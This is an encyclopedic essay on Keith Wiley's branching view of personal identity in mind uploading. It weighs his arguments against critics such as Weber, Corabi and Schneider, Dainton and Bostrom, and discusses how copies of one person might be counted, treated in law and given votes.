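# Keith Wiley on mind uploading, copied persons and the future of brain emulation

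## Keith Wiley's account of uploading and personal identity

Mind uploading is any procedure for continuing a person's mind in something other than the biological brain, usually a computer. It remains hypothetical, but philosophers and engineers argue about it because it sharpens the old question of what makes someone the same person over time. Keith Wiley, a computer scientist, answers with the branching view of identity, which holds that one person can become several. If a procedure copies a mind and two people result, each has an equal claim to have been the person who went in. This view bears on whether an uploaded person has survived, how a court or a family should count several copies of one person and, less directly, how attractive brain emulation looks as a route to advanced AI. Wiley writes about uploading, not AI safety, so mostly other people discuss that last question.

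### Career and writings

Wiley earned a first degree in psychology, focusing on its neurological side, and a doctorate in computer science from the University of New Mexico in 2006. Wiley's interest in uploading predates the doctorate. Interalia Magazine's *Archive of Author* lists Wiley among the original members of the Mind Uploading Research Group, an online community of the mid-1990s. Wiley's bibliography, *Writing*, includes a 1998 novel about a garage hacker who gets uploading to work.

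Wiley's main statement of this view is his 2014 book, *A Taxonomy and Metaphysics of Mind-Uploading*. It catalogues hypothetical uploading procedures, then offers a philosophy for interpreting them. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's profile, *Keith Wiley*, the book's central claim is that all the minds resulting from an upload should receive "equal primacy in their claim to the original identity".

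Three papers developed parts of the book. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2015) compared these two ways of uploading and concluded that a person survives both or neither. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the paper in 2016. In *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity* (2019) and *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* (2023), Wiley challenged the idea that a person goes wherever an unbroken flow of experience goes. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist, founded Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes the science and philosophy of uploading. Wiley sits on its board and is a fellow of the Brain Preservation Foundation, which has awarded prizes for preserving the brain of a small mammal and later that of a large one.

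Wiley has also written many informal essays, some dating from 2001. A notice on Wiley's website warns that the older ones may not match the author's present opinions and were "in effect, written by a person who no longer exists". This is a figure of speech about changed opinions, but it fits slightly awkwardly with Wiley's view that identity is tied to memory. Wiley's position on branching, however, stayed the same from the 2014 book to the 2023 paper.

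### Ways of uploading a mind

Whole-brain emulation means running a detailed model of a particular brain on a computer so that the model does what that brain does. This is technically hard because the relevant processes range in scale from molecular interactions to electric fields across the whole brain, and in duration from under a millisecond to the years over which people learn. Linssen and Koene (2025) describe these difficulties but see no fundamental reason why a simulation of one individual's brain could not behave indistinguishably from the original.

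Uploading adds a claim about the person to the idea of brain emulation. An engineer could run a faithful emulation of someone's brain and still doubt that the person had moved to the new substrate. "The upload" is the neutral term for whoever results and lives in that substrate.

Most of the procedures can be classified by whether devices replace the brain in place or someone scans it and builds a replica from the data, and by whether the original brain is alive afterwards.

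Gradual replacement, as people usually describe it, happens in place and destroys the brain. A microscopic device sits beside each neuron, takes over its role and leaves it to die. This continues steadily until the skull holds a network of artificial cells. Wiley and Koene also consider an abrupt variant, in which the devices first observe all the neurons and then replace them all at once when a master switch is flipped.

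Scan-and-copy normally destroys the brain too. Technicians preserve it by deep cooling or by infusing it with plastic, cut it into thin slices and image each slice. They use the images to infer the connectome, the full wiring of the neurons. They then recreate the brain as a simulation or a physical replica and start it running.

However, a scan might leave the original unharmed. In the 2023 paper's central case, a person lies on a scanner bed or puts on a scanner helmet, and stays awake throughout. Afterwards that person goes home, while an upload with the same memories is awake somewhere else.

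The remaining combination, replacement in place that spares the brain, gets little attention. Wiley and Koene point out that it is conceivable and refer readers to a group of scenarios in the 2014 book. In a simple illustration (not taken from Wiley), each device takes over its neuron's work but keeps the neuron intact and idle. When the devices form a complete network, someone moves that network into a separate body and wakes the neurons. Two people now exist, although nobody has scanned and rebuilt anything. The case matters because many people suppose that only scanning can produce duplicates.

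Wiley also sorts procedures more finely, by what each interrupts. A procedure can be discontinuous in space (the mind resumes in a new location), in matter (the new substrate is complete before activity resumes), in time (activity pauses) or in function (activity stops everywhere and restarts from scratch). The comparison also includes teleportation and cryonics, the storage of a body or brain at very low temperature in the hope of revival, although cryonics uploads nothing.

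| Procedure | Space | Matter | Time | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan-and-copy | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| Gradual replacement | continuous | continuous | continuous | continuous |
| Cryonics with revival | continuous | continuous | broken | broken |
| Instant teleportation of the pattern into new matter | broken | broken | continuous | continuous |
| Teleportation by a beam of the original matter | broken | continuous | continuous | continuous |

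The row for gradual replacement is accurate at the scale of the whole brain. Wiley disputes it at the scale of single neurons because each device sits a short distance from the neuron it replaces.

### The theories Wiley rejects

People discussing uploading constantly confuse two meanings of "the same". Two things are qualitatively identical if they are exactly alike, as two new coins from one mint very nearly are. They are numerically identical if they are one and the same thing, as the morning star and the evening star are both Venus. A woman of fifty is qualitatively very different from the girl of five she used to be, yet most people would call her numerically the same person. Everyone agrees that a perfect upload is qualitatively identical to the person who was scanned, but they disagree about whether it is numerically the same person.

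Theories of personal identity give different answers. The nondestructive scan separates them well, because afterwards there are two candidates.

- On the same-body theory, a person is wherever a particular body or brain is, so only the one who gets up from the scanner bed is the earlier person.
- On the nonbranching psychological theory, a person continues in whoever inherits the memories and character, provided there is only one heir. Here there are two, so neither qualifies.
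- On Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, identity goes to the later person most similar to the earlier one. That is normally the one with the original body, and the upload qualifies only if that body is gone.
- On the spatio-temporal theory, a person has to follow a continuous path through space and time, as a physical object does. An upload that starts up across the room has not done so.
- On the stream-of-consciousness theory, a person goes where the flow of experience goes, and those who use the theory against uploading say that it stays in the original body.

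In Wiley's half-comic essay *The Obligatory Mind Uploading Blockchain Crossover Article* (2017), a character named Alice rejects one established theory of personal identity after another, and then rejects branching as well, against Wiley's advice. This leaves her with no theory to determine which of the two women who come out of the procedure is really Alice, so she decides to settle it with a coin toss.

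### Branching identity, step by step

Wiley explains the view as a sequence of thoughts. Before the procedure, one person has thoughts A, B and C, in that order. After the copying, the sequence continues in two brains, or in a brain and a computer. One has thought D1 and the other has thought D2. Both remember A, B and C, but neither remembers the other's fourth thought.

On the branching view, each of the two can correctly say "I was the person who had thought C", regardless of which has the older body. This does not make them the same person as each other, because their experiences and memories differ from D onward. D, the point of divergence, may come within moments of the copying, or much later if both brains stay dormant for a while. Wiley compares this branching to mitosis, or cell division, where biologists do not ask which daughter cell is the original and which is the copy.

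This view rests on a distinction between types and tokens. A type is a pattern, and a token is one physical instance of it. Wiley's example is Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, a single type whose tokens include thousands of scores and recordings. A copyist who writes out a new manuscript adds a token but does not create another symphony. In the same way, a person's mind and memories up to a given moment form a type, which has two tokens just after a nondestructive upload. Wiley thinks the word "copy" properly describes the new body or computer, and that people are mistaken to apply it to the person.

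Wiley cites the philosopher Mark Walker for a similar use of the distinction, though Walker concedes more. In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker accepts that uploading loses the token, counts that as a drawback, and argues that there may be good reason to upload anyway.

The comparison with a symphony explains only part of Wiley's view. A finished score does not change, but a person acquires new memories every minute, so the person thinking D1 is a slightly different type from the person who thought C. Something else must connect them, and Wiley thinks it is memory. He locates identity in a person's experience of their memories in the "specious present", the brief stretch of time that a person experiences as now.

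Because memory points only backward, Wiley concludes that identity does too, as a relation from a later person to an earlier one. "Who was I?" has an answer because there is only one past, but Wiley calls "Which of them will I be?" a badly formed question with no answer. Before the procedure, a person can ask only how people in the future will look back. If one of them remembers going in and coming out as an upload, then the person who went in has experienced uploading.

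### Why this is not identity in the mathematical sense

Let C, D1 and D2 now stand for the people who have those thoughts. Suppose that the branching view meant identity in the strict sense, the one that the equals sign expresses. Then:

1. D1 = C, because the first person after the copying is the earlier person.
2. D2 = C, because the second is too.
3. Therefore D1 = D2, because things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

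The third line is false, because D1 may be looking at the ceiling of the clinic while D2 looks at another room, and one thing cannot both have and lack the same experience. Some part of the argument must therefore be rejected. A same-body theorist rejects the second line, and a nonbranching psychological theorist rejects the first two. Wiley keeps the idea behind the first two lines but does not treat the relation they describe as identity.

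A one-way relation takes its place, which the word "was" expresses fairly well, as in "D1 was C" and "D2 was C." This does not make D1 and D2 the same person, just as having the same mother does not make two sisters the same woman. The contradiction disappears, but the relation is looser than what philosophers usually mean by numerical identity.

The strict notion of identity runs into trouble even without copying. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid imagined a brave officer who remembers his boyhood and later becomes a general who remembers being the officer but has forgotten the boy. If memory makes identity, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy. Wiley and Koene respond by separating identity from survival. On their account, identity can come in degrees and fade over a lifetime, until a man of eighty shares none of it with the child he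 was. They treat survival as all or nothing, and nobody would say that the child had died along the way.

Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) set the terms for most of this debate, took the opposite approach to the same difficulty. He held that identity cannot branch, and argued that "Relation R", the continuation of a person's memories and psychology, is what matters instead. This relation can hold between one earlier person and two later ones. Wiley would say that D1 and D2 were both C, whereas Parfit would say that neither is identical with C but both have what is worth wanting in survival.

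The two disagree on few, if any, facts about the case. Wiley comes close to admitting this, and blames much of the long dispute on philosophers sloppily using one word, "identity", for both a relation between numbers and a relation between people. The reason given for keeping the word is that people are deeply inclined to think of one another in terms of identity. That seems a fair reason, but fear of death, ownership and guilt are all tied to being the same person, and a reader who accepts Wiley's looser sense of "same person" still has to ask which of them apply in that sense.

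Wiley does not claim to have invented the branching view. Michael Cerullo defended a very similar one in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2015, a few months after Wiley's book came out, and Wiley and Koene thank him for help with the short version of their joint paper. Cerullo gives a more definite criterion, that a later being continues an earlier one if it contains at least half of the earlier one's psychological structure. He draws that figure from surgical patients who keep their sense of self after losing one hemisphere of the brain. He focuses on whether consciousness continues, and concludes that it can continue in two places at once. Wiley emphasizes what each person remembers, and by 2023 he had come to regard the stream of consciousness as irrelevant to personal identity.

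## Whether a person survives uploading

Many people who would accept gradual replacement would refuse scan-and-copy, because they believe that the gradual method keeps a person alive, whereas scanning kills the person and leaves somebody else with the memories. Wiley and Koene call this view a fallacy. They consider only destructive procedures and assume that the technology works perfectly. They also assume that scan-and-copy produces a physical network of artificial neurons, not a program on an ordinary computer, so both methods yield the same object down to the last atom. Critics who call an upload "just a copy" often grant that it would think and behave exactly like the original, so the disagreement is only about identity.

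### From scan-and-copy to gradual replacement

The abrupt variant of replacement lies between the two methods: devices take over from all the neurons at the flip of a switch. Technicians could instead freeze the brain at the moment they would have flipped the switch, scan it and build the artificial brain elsewhere. The artificial brain would be the same, but across the room from the old neurons instead of microns away. Wiley and Koene ask how that distance could decide whether the person survives.

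If there is a sharp cutoff, a person might survive a move of 93 centimetres and die in a move of 94, even though both moves produce identical brains. Alternatively, survival might fade as the distance grows, so that one brain would house 80 per cent of the old person and 20 per cent of a new one, while an identical brain further away would house half of each. Wiley and Koene cannot see what it would mean to bring a fifth of a new person into existence, or what physical mechanism would give the nearer brain a larger share of the old one. They conclude that distance makes no difference. They also suspect that people ignore microns and worry about metres only because of the size of human bodies, and ask whether much smaller or larger aliens would put the cutoff in the same place.

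Abrupt and gradual replacement differ in speed, which raises the same dilemma. Either replacement becomes fatal at some exact number of neurons per second, or the faster the procedure, the less the resulting person is the original. Wiley and Koene again reject both options, so they equate gradual replacement with abrupt replacement, and abrupt replacement with scan-and-copy. Other philosophers, including David Chalmers, had already discussed the range of speeds, and Wiley and Koene connected it to the range of distances.

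This resembles the paradox of the heap, in which someone removes one grain of sand at a time, never seems to cross a boundary, and ends up calling a single grain a heap. Wiley and Koene reply that everyone agrees a heap differs from a grain and the only puzzle is where the change happens, whereas people dispute whether the two ends of the uploading series differ at all. That is a good answer to someone who has only a hunch that they differ, but it works less well against someone with an independent reason to think so, who can say that survival, like being a heap, has no exact boundary.

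Besides distance, scan-and-copy also differs from abrupt replacement in stopping all brain activity for a while, which abrupt replacement need not do. Wiley's later papers discuss this interruption using cases of patients who recovered from extreme cooling.

Even if every link holds, the chain shows only that a person survives both methods or neither. Someone who regards gradual replacement as a slow death can accept the whole chain and conclude that scan-and-copy is death too. Wiley and Koene need a separate argument to show that the person survives, and theirs is much shorter. They point to things that people already treat as lasting through a change of matter, such as waves, colonies and human bodies. They also distinguish types from tokens, arguing that the biological brain and the artificial brain that follows it are successive tokens of one type, and that the person survives as that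 type.

### Whether a person can jump through space

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider (2012), in *The Metaphysics of Uploading*, doubt that a person could get from a brain to a computer. Ordinary things travel along a continuous path, but an uploaded person would have to leave one place and turn up in another without passing through the space between, which they find unprecedented and odd. They are also pessimistic about gradual replacement because they think it raises the same difficulties, so a proof that the two methods are equivalent would not count against their view.

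Wiley and Koene reply that minds have no location. A brain instantiates a mind but does not contain it, they argue, so nothing has to travel. They point out that gradual replacement also involves jumps, because each neuron's function passes to a device centred roughly 10 to 100 microns away.

If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons jumps 10 microns, the jumps add up to 860 kilometres. At 100 microns each, they add up to 8,600 kilometres. Wiley's 2019 paper gives tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is about a hundred times too low for its own inputs. Given the total distance, Wiley and Koene ask what difference a jump of a few metres across a room could make.

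The sum is correct, but it does not measure how far a person has moved. If a thousand people in a theatre each move half a metre to the next seat, they cover 500 metres between them, but the audience has moved only half a metre. Similarly, the artificial brain ends up no more than about 100 microns from the old one. Corabi and Schneider could even say that this is the step-by-step transition that scan-and-copy lacks. Wiley and Koene's argument shows only that replacement in place also involves some displacement.

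Their figures for speed are more useful because they show how fast a "gradual" procedure would have to be. A 100-day procedure lasts 8.64 million seconds, so it must replace about 10,000 neurons every second. A one-day procedure must replace about a million per second. Anyone who thinks a person survives because the replacement is slow has to explain why either rate counts as slow.

### Weber's defence of the gradual method

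Clas Weber, a philosopher at the University of Western Australia, tries to supply the reason that the chain assumes nobody has. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* (2025) defends "selective optimism", the view that a person can survive gradual replacement but not scan-and-copy. Weber rejects the step that equates abrupt with gradual replacement. He does not contest the comparison of distances, though he notes, without pressing the point, that a series of irrelevant differences can add up to a relevant one.

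Weber begins with ordinary objects. A car with a few new parts is still the same car, but if mechanics scrapped every part overnight and assembled the same model from new ones, the owner would have a different car. He attributes the difference to "immanent causation", the process by which an object's earlier states bring about its later ones, rather than to speed itself. A new part needs time in place, doing its job, to become an old part and help bring about the object's later states, time that sudden replacement does not allow.

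A toy model quantifies the idea for an object with 100 parts, where each new part takes three units of time to become an old one. If one part is replaced per unit of time, three parts are new at any moment once the process is under way, so old parts do 97 per cent of the causal work. That share falls to 85 per cent at five parts per unit, 70 per cent at ten, and zero when all the parts are replaced at once.

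Weber gives no estimate of how long an artificial neuron would take to become an old part of a brain, but which procedures look safe depends on it. If it takes a day, only about 1 per cent of the brain would be new at any moment during the 100-day procedure, but every part would still be new at the end of the one-day procedure. If it takes an hour, no more than about 4 per cent would be new at any moment during the one-day procedure, so that procedure looks safe too.

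Wiley and Koene could answer that the old brain does cause the state of the new one, even in the abrupt case, because the devices learn their behaviour from the neurons. Weber would have to say that this is the wrong kind of causation, since it runs from one object to another. Whether he is right depends on the theory of identity. The narrow psychological view requires the same brain, or something continuous with it, to carry a person's mental life forward. On the wide view, any cause will do. Weber regards the narrow view as the closest to a standard one, but Wiley's position fits the wide view, and the example of the car does not force him to abandon that position.

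Weber is therefore right in the narrower dispute that preferring gradual replacement is not a fallacy, because a person with a respectable theory of identity has a reason for it. Even if both procedures yield identical products, that does not settle whether the person survives each one, since a perfect duplicate with no causal connection to someone would not be their successor. But Weber does not claim to have proved that scan-and-copy kills, and his view has a drawback, because he must accept either a hidden cutoff or borderline cases in which it is indeterminate whether someone survived. He thinks borderline survival seems absurd only because people imagine their own future from the inside and cannot picture half having an experience.

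Wiley thinks that gradual replacement may take centuries longer to develop than scan-and-copy, so people who wrongly reject scanning would die when it could have saved them. People who wrongly accept scanning could also die needlessly, if they are healthy when they undergo a scan that kills them.

### When the original wakes up too

A nondestructive upload leaves two candidates for the original person, and most people feel sure it is the one with the biological body. In their telling, you lie down in the scanner, nothing seems to happen, and you get up to find a machine that thinks it is you. Wiley objects that calling the biological person "you" assumes the answer. He retells the story with neutral labels, B for the person with the biological body and U for the upload. Both remember going in, but B thinks the procedure failed and U thinks it worked. Told this way, the story gives no reason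 to trust B over U.

The habit persists in recent philosophy. Wang (2026) argues that if an upload is conscious, its consciousness belongs to "it" and no longer to "me". Wiley would say that we need a theory of identity before we can choose between these pronouns, so the choice can't establish the theory. That seems right, but it only removes a bad argument for favouring B, because a same-body theorist can favour B without imagining the procedure from the inside.

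Wiley next argues against treating the feeling of having stayed put as evidence of identity. People fall asleep in cars and wake up somewhere else. Virtual-reality headsets can make people who are awake feel that they are in another place or even another body. Nobody thinks that either experience replaces the person. Wiley then imagines a clinic that places the upload in a room exactly like the scanning room, while B wears a headset that suddenly shows a different room. U feels that nothing has happened, while B feels teleported. If felt continuity decided identity, U would now be the original. Wiley concludes that neither can tell from experience which one is the upload.

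This shows that the senses are poor evidence, but there may still be a fact they don't reveal. Twins whose nurses mixed up their name tags cannot remember which of them was born first, although one of them was.

That leaves the inner flow of thought. Wiley points out that his opponents usually concede that U's thoughts follow on from the earlier person's as smoothly as B's do. But they concede only that U's stream of thought *seems* unbroken, which is less than he needs. They can still say that only B's is unbroken, because only B's next thought arose in the brain that produced the last one.

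### Patients who recover from extreme cooling

A person scanned under anaesthetic has no conscious stream to follow. Those who base survival on this stream often reply that some brain activity continues and ties the person to the original body. Wiley answers by citing people whom doctors revived after they fell into freezing water and their body temperatures dropped to about 13.0 to 13.7°C. He says neurons stop working below roughly 21°C. By 2023 he was writing that a survivor had gone a full hour without any of their 86 billion neurons firing.

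Wiley takes the 13.7°C figure from a case report in *The Lancet* and the 13.0°C figure from a news story. For the 21°C threshold, he cites a paper on a laboratory method of deactivating brain tissue by cooling it. He infers the hour of total silence from these temperatures, but a body cools gradually, so time in the water is not the same as time below 21°C. Heart surgery provides stronger evidence, because surgeons cool some patients on purpose and a paper Wiley cites, by Mizrahi and colleagues (1989), deals with "electrocerebral silence", a flat recording of the brain's electrical activity. A flat recording does not prove that no neuron fired anywhere, but the argument requires only that organized activity of the kind that could support experience had stopped.

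The prospect of a gap in brain activity can be frightening. In *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010), Hayworth asks the reader to imagine being a patient who faces an hour of brain death during surgery and has read enough about consciousness to doubt that anyone could come back from it. Yet families and doctors do not treat revived patients as replacements.

Wiley uses a thought experiment to answer the objection that a person would be lost if the brain got colder. In it, the limit is 12°C. A hospital records that Alice's brain fell below this temperature and Bob's did not, so Alice spends her life believing that she is a copy. Decades later, someone discovers that both readings were wrong and that only Bob's brain fell below 12°C. Nothing in either life had revealed the mistake. Wiley concludes that we should drop a supposed fact that no test could detect and that makes no difference to anyone's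 experience.

That standard counts against Wiley's own view too, because no scan or interview could show whether B and U were both the earlier person or only one of them was. He can still argue that branching is the simpler theory.

The cooling cases show that a person can survive a complete pause, or something very close to one, which supports the view that a person could survive the interruption in scan-and-copy. But every patient woke up with the same brain, so the cases do not show that a person can survive the move to a new one. Weber and the same-body theorists can therefore accept the medical evidence without changing their minds.

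### Experience or memory

The philosopher Barry Dainton has a version of the stream theory that also accounts for cooling. As Wiley reports it, Dainton and Tim Bayne hold that a person persists where the *capacity* for continuous experience persists, even when it is not in use. A chilled brain that can recover has that capacity. Wiley calls this a reasonable way to bridge the gap in experience, but thinks the capacity to experience one's memories is what must persist.

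Dainton's thought experiments separate continuity of experience from continuity of psychology. A machine strips away someone's memories and character without interrupting their experience, and the old psychology continues in someone else. Dainton thinks the person obviously goes with the experience, while Wiley thinks they obviously go with the memories. Dainton appeals to dreams, in which people may have little connection with their waking psychology and yet are still themselves. Wiley answers that we remember our dreams. But people forget most of them, and if a forgotten nightmare frightened the sleeper, then memory is not the only thing that makes an experience one's own.

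### Whether one person can become two

Another objection, which does not depend on the stream, concerns duplicates. If a person could survive one upload, a technician could make a second from the same data, and that person would then have become two people. According to the objection, nobody can literally become two people, so nobody survives even one upload. Weber argues in *The multiplicity objection against uploading optimism* (*Synthese*, 2025) that pessimists cannot establish that optimism has this consequence, and that it is plausible that one person could become several distinct people. So although he defends those who reject scan-and-copy, he does not think the possibility of duplicates is a good reason to reject it.

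Wiley and Koene note that the threat of duplication is no reason to prefer the gradual method, because replacement in place could also produce duplicates. Wiley's answer is the branching view, which avoids contradiction by replacing strict identity with a looser relation. Whether that relation amounts to survival depends on what it consists of.

### What memory has to do

The comparison with a symphony cannot explain survival on its own, because a person's pattern changes with every new memory. It also implies that a person who was simply a type could never die, since types are eternal on Wiley's Platonic view. Burning every score of Beethoven's Fifth, for example, would not destroy the type. Goldwater's *Uploads, Faxes, and You* (2021) argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, and that uploading therefore conflicts with the leading theories of personal identity,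 which treat the mind as a particular thing.

Wiley therefore relies on memory. But a stranger might acquire someone's memories by chance, and it would be odd to say that the stranger had been that person. To exclude the stranger, Wiley needs to require that the memories come from the original experiences in a suitable way, which again raises Weber's question about which kinds of cause are suitable.

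Memory loss raises another difficulty. Wiley says that patients with dementia or severe amnesia are best described as having lost their identity. Yet Wiley and Koene hold that survival stays complete until death, however much identity fades. If so, a patient who remembers nothing has still survived, and something other than memory must explain why. An obvious explanation is that the patient's brain continues, but Wiley cannot use it, because a scanned and replaced brain does not continue.

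Focusing on the present moment can also lead to a much bleaker view than Wiley's. In *She won’t be me*, Blackmore holds that each time she seems to be conscious, there is a new self that soon gives way to another or to none. Wiley avoids this conclusion only if remembering an earlier moment is enough to make someone the person who lived it.

### Looking ahead to the procedure

People deciding whether to upload want to know what will happen to them. In *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, Gäb (2023) asks whether you could survive your bodily death this way. Wiley holds that questions about who someone will become have no answer. Yet in his 2023 paper he advises people who don't want a disappointed branch of themselves left in the old body to insist on destructive uploading, "confident of their survival".

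The two statements are consistent if "I will survive" is only a forecast that someone will remember being me and feel that they survived. Wiley suggests replacing the claim with almost exactly this forecast. It is sensible, and it comes true every morning when people wake up. But someone afraid of the procedure already knows that the upload will remember being them, and wants to know whether that is enough for them to survive.

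A woman about to have a nondestructive brain scan might wonder whether to expect to wake up in her original body or as the upload. On Wiley's view, her question has no answer. If the clinic then decides to destroy her brain during the scan, the upload will have the same memories as before, and the only change is that nobody will wake up in her original body. If she could not say "I will be the upload" before the change of plan, the destruction of her brain does not entitle her to say it now. She can be confident only that someone will look back on her life as their own.

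*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* draws on Parfit to make a similar point about the wish to become posthuman. People usually want the change for reasons that assume the intuitive view of identity, but think it possible for reasons that assume a revisionary one. Wiley faces much the same difficulty, because he loosens the meaning of "same person" enough for an upload to qualify, then offers the reassurance that people associate with the stricter sense. He could reply that the stricter sense was always an illusion and that ordinary survival only ever met the looser one. If so, uploading may be as good as ordinary survival, though ordinary survival is less than most people thought it was.

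## How to count and treat several copies of one person

If ordinary survival means that someone later remembers being you, uploading can give you several survivors at once, and other people have to decide what they owe each one. Wiley discussed this in a 2016 interview with the futurist Adam Ford. His answers depend on whether the copies have diverged.

### Awake copies and frozen copies

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill the people on one track unless someone diverts it onto another, where it will kill different people. If one track holds five unrelated people and the other holds six awake copies of one person, Wiley counts this as five against six. Awake copies diverge within a fraction of a second because each sees the scene from a slightly different place, so they are already six persons. Anyone who wants to save the greater number should save the copies.

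The six brains outweigh the five when they are awake, but Wiley suggests that they count as only one if they are preserved and inactive, because no copy then has a thought or memory that the others lack. This holds even if one of the six is the original brain, since destroying the original is no worse than destroying an upload.

It seems to follow that a technician could destroy any five of the six copies without ending a person, and that the whole loss comes from destroying the last. If six technicians each destroy one copy at the same moment, together they end a person, though each can truthfully say that their own act alone would not have done so. This doesn't refute Wiley, because similar puzzles arise wherever several people jointly cause a harm, but it does mean that nobody can work out what a frozen copy is worth without knowing what will happen to the others.

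If someone later revives all six, they become six persons. Wiley does not know whether the mere potential to diverge already counts. This is a large gap. If a hospital planned to wake all six tomorrow morning, the choice in a trolley case would be between five persons and one tonight, but between five and six tomorrow afternoon.

The best reason to count each frozen copy's potential to live a separate life is that Wiley already relies on a similar idea. On his view, a frozen brain counts as somebody only because it could run again. If that is enough to make six frozen brains count as one person, it is not obvious why it can't make them count as six. The best reason not to count this potential is that one remaining brain would preserve all of the person's memories. The other five lives have not started, so preventing them looks more like deciding not to have children than like killing. This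 second answer probably fits Wiley's view better, because he ties identity to memories and the spare copies have no memories of their own.

### Copies that run in lockstep

Some copies might be awake and still never diverge. In *Quantity of experience*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) describes two identical computers that run the same mind in the same simulated surroundings. If both start in the same state and nothing random intervenes, they go through the same sequence of states for as long as they run. By Wiley's rule they should count as one person, since they have only one set of memories, and the rule would favor saving five people on the other track over six such computers.

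Bostrom argues that there are nevertheless two streams of experience, a thesis he calls Duplication. The rival thesis, Unification, is that there is only one stream, with two physical bases. He imagines someone about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification were true, the copy would add no pain, so pain would be no reason not to make it. He finds this hard to believe, and equally hard to believe that torturing someone would become less wrong if an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed somewhere else.

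He also considers an infinite universe, in which every possible human brain state probably occurs somewhere whatever anyone does. Under Unification, nobody in such a universe could add a pain or a pleasure to the total. Unification would also weaken the evidence we get from observation. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin, but in an infinite universe some observers would get 3.1 by chance. We trust our reading because correct readings are much more common than wrong ones. If identical experiences merged into one, each possible experience would occur exactly once, and correct readings would no longer be more common.

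The philosopher Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit supporter of Unification that Bostrom could find. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap matching pieces until all the tissue has changed ends. Zuboff reasons that if you were one of the brains, you would end up on the other side without ever crossing the table, so you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there were two streams throughout, and that it makes no difference which lump of tissue we call which brain.

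Bostrom's view doesn't directly contradict Wiley's, because Bostrom says he is counting experiences, not persons, and allows that one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once. But it does mean that the number of persons cannot settle how to treat copies. Six lockstep copies in agony would be one person by Wiley's rule and six agonies by Bostrom's, and someone with enough painkiller for one copy would have good reason to count agonies rather than persons.

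The two counts also change differently over time. If a light flashes in one computer's simulated room but not in the other's, one person becomes two under Wiley's rule, although the amount of experience has hardly changed.

Bostrom's account of how a second stream of experience begins bears on the point Wiley leaves open. He imagines splitting a computer lengthwise, starting with a single copper wire. At first, if something blocked the upper half of the wire, current would flow around it through the lower half. Then someone slides insulation between the halves. The same signals pass as before, but the halves no longer depend on each other. Once every component has been split like this, there are two computers that would respond separately if they received different inputs. Bostrom thinks the duplication happens at this point, before anyone moves the computers apart and before they do anything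 different. So for running minds, he treats something very close to the potential to diverge as enough to make two. Frozen brains have no experience to double, so his argument doesn't settle how to count them.

Bostrom thinks the number of experiences need not be a whole number. Suppose a computer's parts are only somewhat reliable, but on one run they all happen to do what reliable parts would have done. He sees no sharp degree of unreliability at which the experience would vanish, so he suggests that such a run might produce 0.85 of a stream of experience, which would feel no different to the person having it. This idea is much more speculative than the argument about pain, which does not depend on it.

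### Who gets the house

Wiley gives the upload and the person in the old body equal standing, so a court or a family could not dismiss the upload as a mere copy. But he shows little interest in the legal side, and equal standing does not provide another way to settle a dispute.

Suppose Alice owned a house, owed money and was married, and two people now remember being her. They could sell the house and halve the proceeds. The debt is harder to divide. The lender should not collect it twice, but should not lose half of it if one of the two disappears. Making both liable until the full sum has been paid once would probably work. Alice's husband agreed to marry one Alice, and may want to live with one of them, both or neither. Even if the two women have equal standing, neither has a right to his company. If Alice committed a crime before the scan, both remember doing it, but sentencing each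 to ten years would mean twenty years in prison for one offence.

In his 2017 essay about the coin toss, Wiley describes a scheme for dividing a life. The winner takes over Alice's legal and contractual obligations, and the loser starts again as a new person, perhaps with half of Alice's money if Alice arranged that beforehand. A public ledger that nobody can alter records the result, and each woman holds a private cryptographic key to prove which one she is. Wiley concedes that the loser, who feels just as much like Alice as the winner does, may need a lot of therapy.

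A coin toss is a good way to allocate something indivisible between two people with equal claims, but a poor way to find out which of them is Alice. The practical half of the scheme might therefore suit someone who accepts branching better than someone who rejects it. Settling matters in advance also helps, because both women remember making the agreement and, on Wiley's view, both were the person who made it. Neither can complain that a stranger signed away her house, but the husband and the bank were not parties to the agreement.

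Wiley's fiction offers a way around the dispute. *Contemplating Oblivion* (Wiley, 2024) introduces his novel of the same name, set a million years from now, when people send one branch of themselves across the galaxy while another stays at home. Everyone accepts both branches as equal descendants of the original person. When the traveller returns, the two can merge into one person who keeps both sets of memories, which would leave one owner for the house. But merging complicates Wiley's claim that looking backward always gives a clear answer, because the merged person was two different people before the merge.

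### Votes and incomes when copying is cheap

A million copies of Alice would raise constitutional problems as well as the family-court problems raised by two. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider what happens to ordinary political principles when minds can reproduce as fast as software. If every copy has a vote, whoever can afford the most copies wins elections. If every copy can draw a basic income, the state soon runs out of money, or the payment falls below what a human being needs to live. Giving the money to those who would benefit most would not help the humans, because digital minds may be far cheaper to support. In one of their examples, the energy that sustains one person for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

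They ask what rules people would accept if human beings could do the same. If anyone could produce a baby every few minutes, societies would probably require parents to post a bond to cover the child's needs, or ration permits. If anyone could produce exact copies of themselves, the creator might have to share a single vote with the copies. Six people descended from one voter would then each have a sixth of a vote, so nobody would gain power by copying themselves.

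Shulman and Bostrom leave it unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. Under Wiley's rule, it is the same person until the copies diverge and a new person afterwards, so anyone who adopts both ideas has to accept that some full persons have only a fraction of a vote. That seems tolerable on the day after the copying, but much less so after thirty years, when the six have different jobs, families and politics and share only a distant past. It is also hard to reconcile with a principle that Shulman and Bostrom endorse, that two beings alike in function and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. Copies could perhaps wait some years for a full vote, as children do. Winning an election by copying would then be slow, and nobody would be permanently limited to a fraction of a vote.

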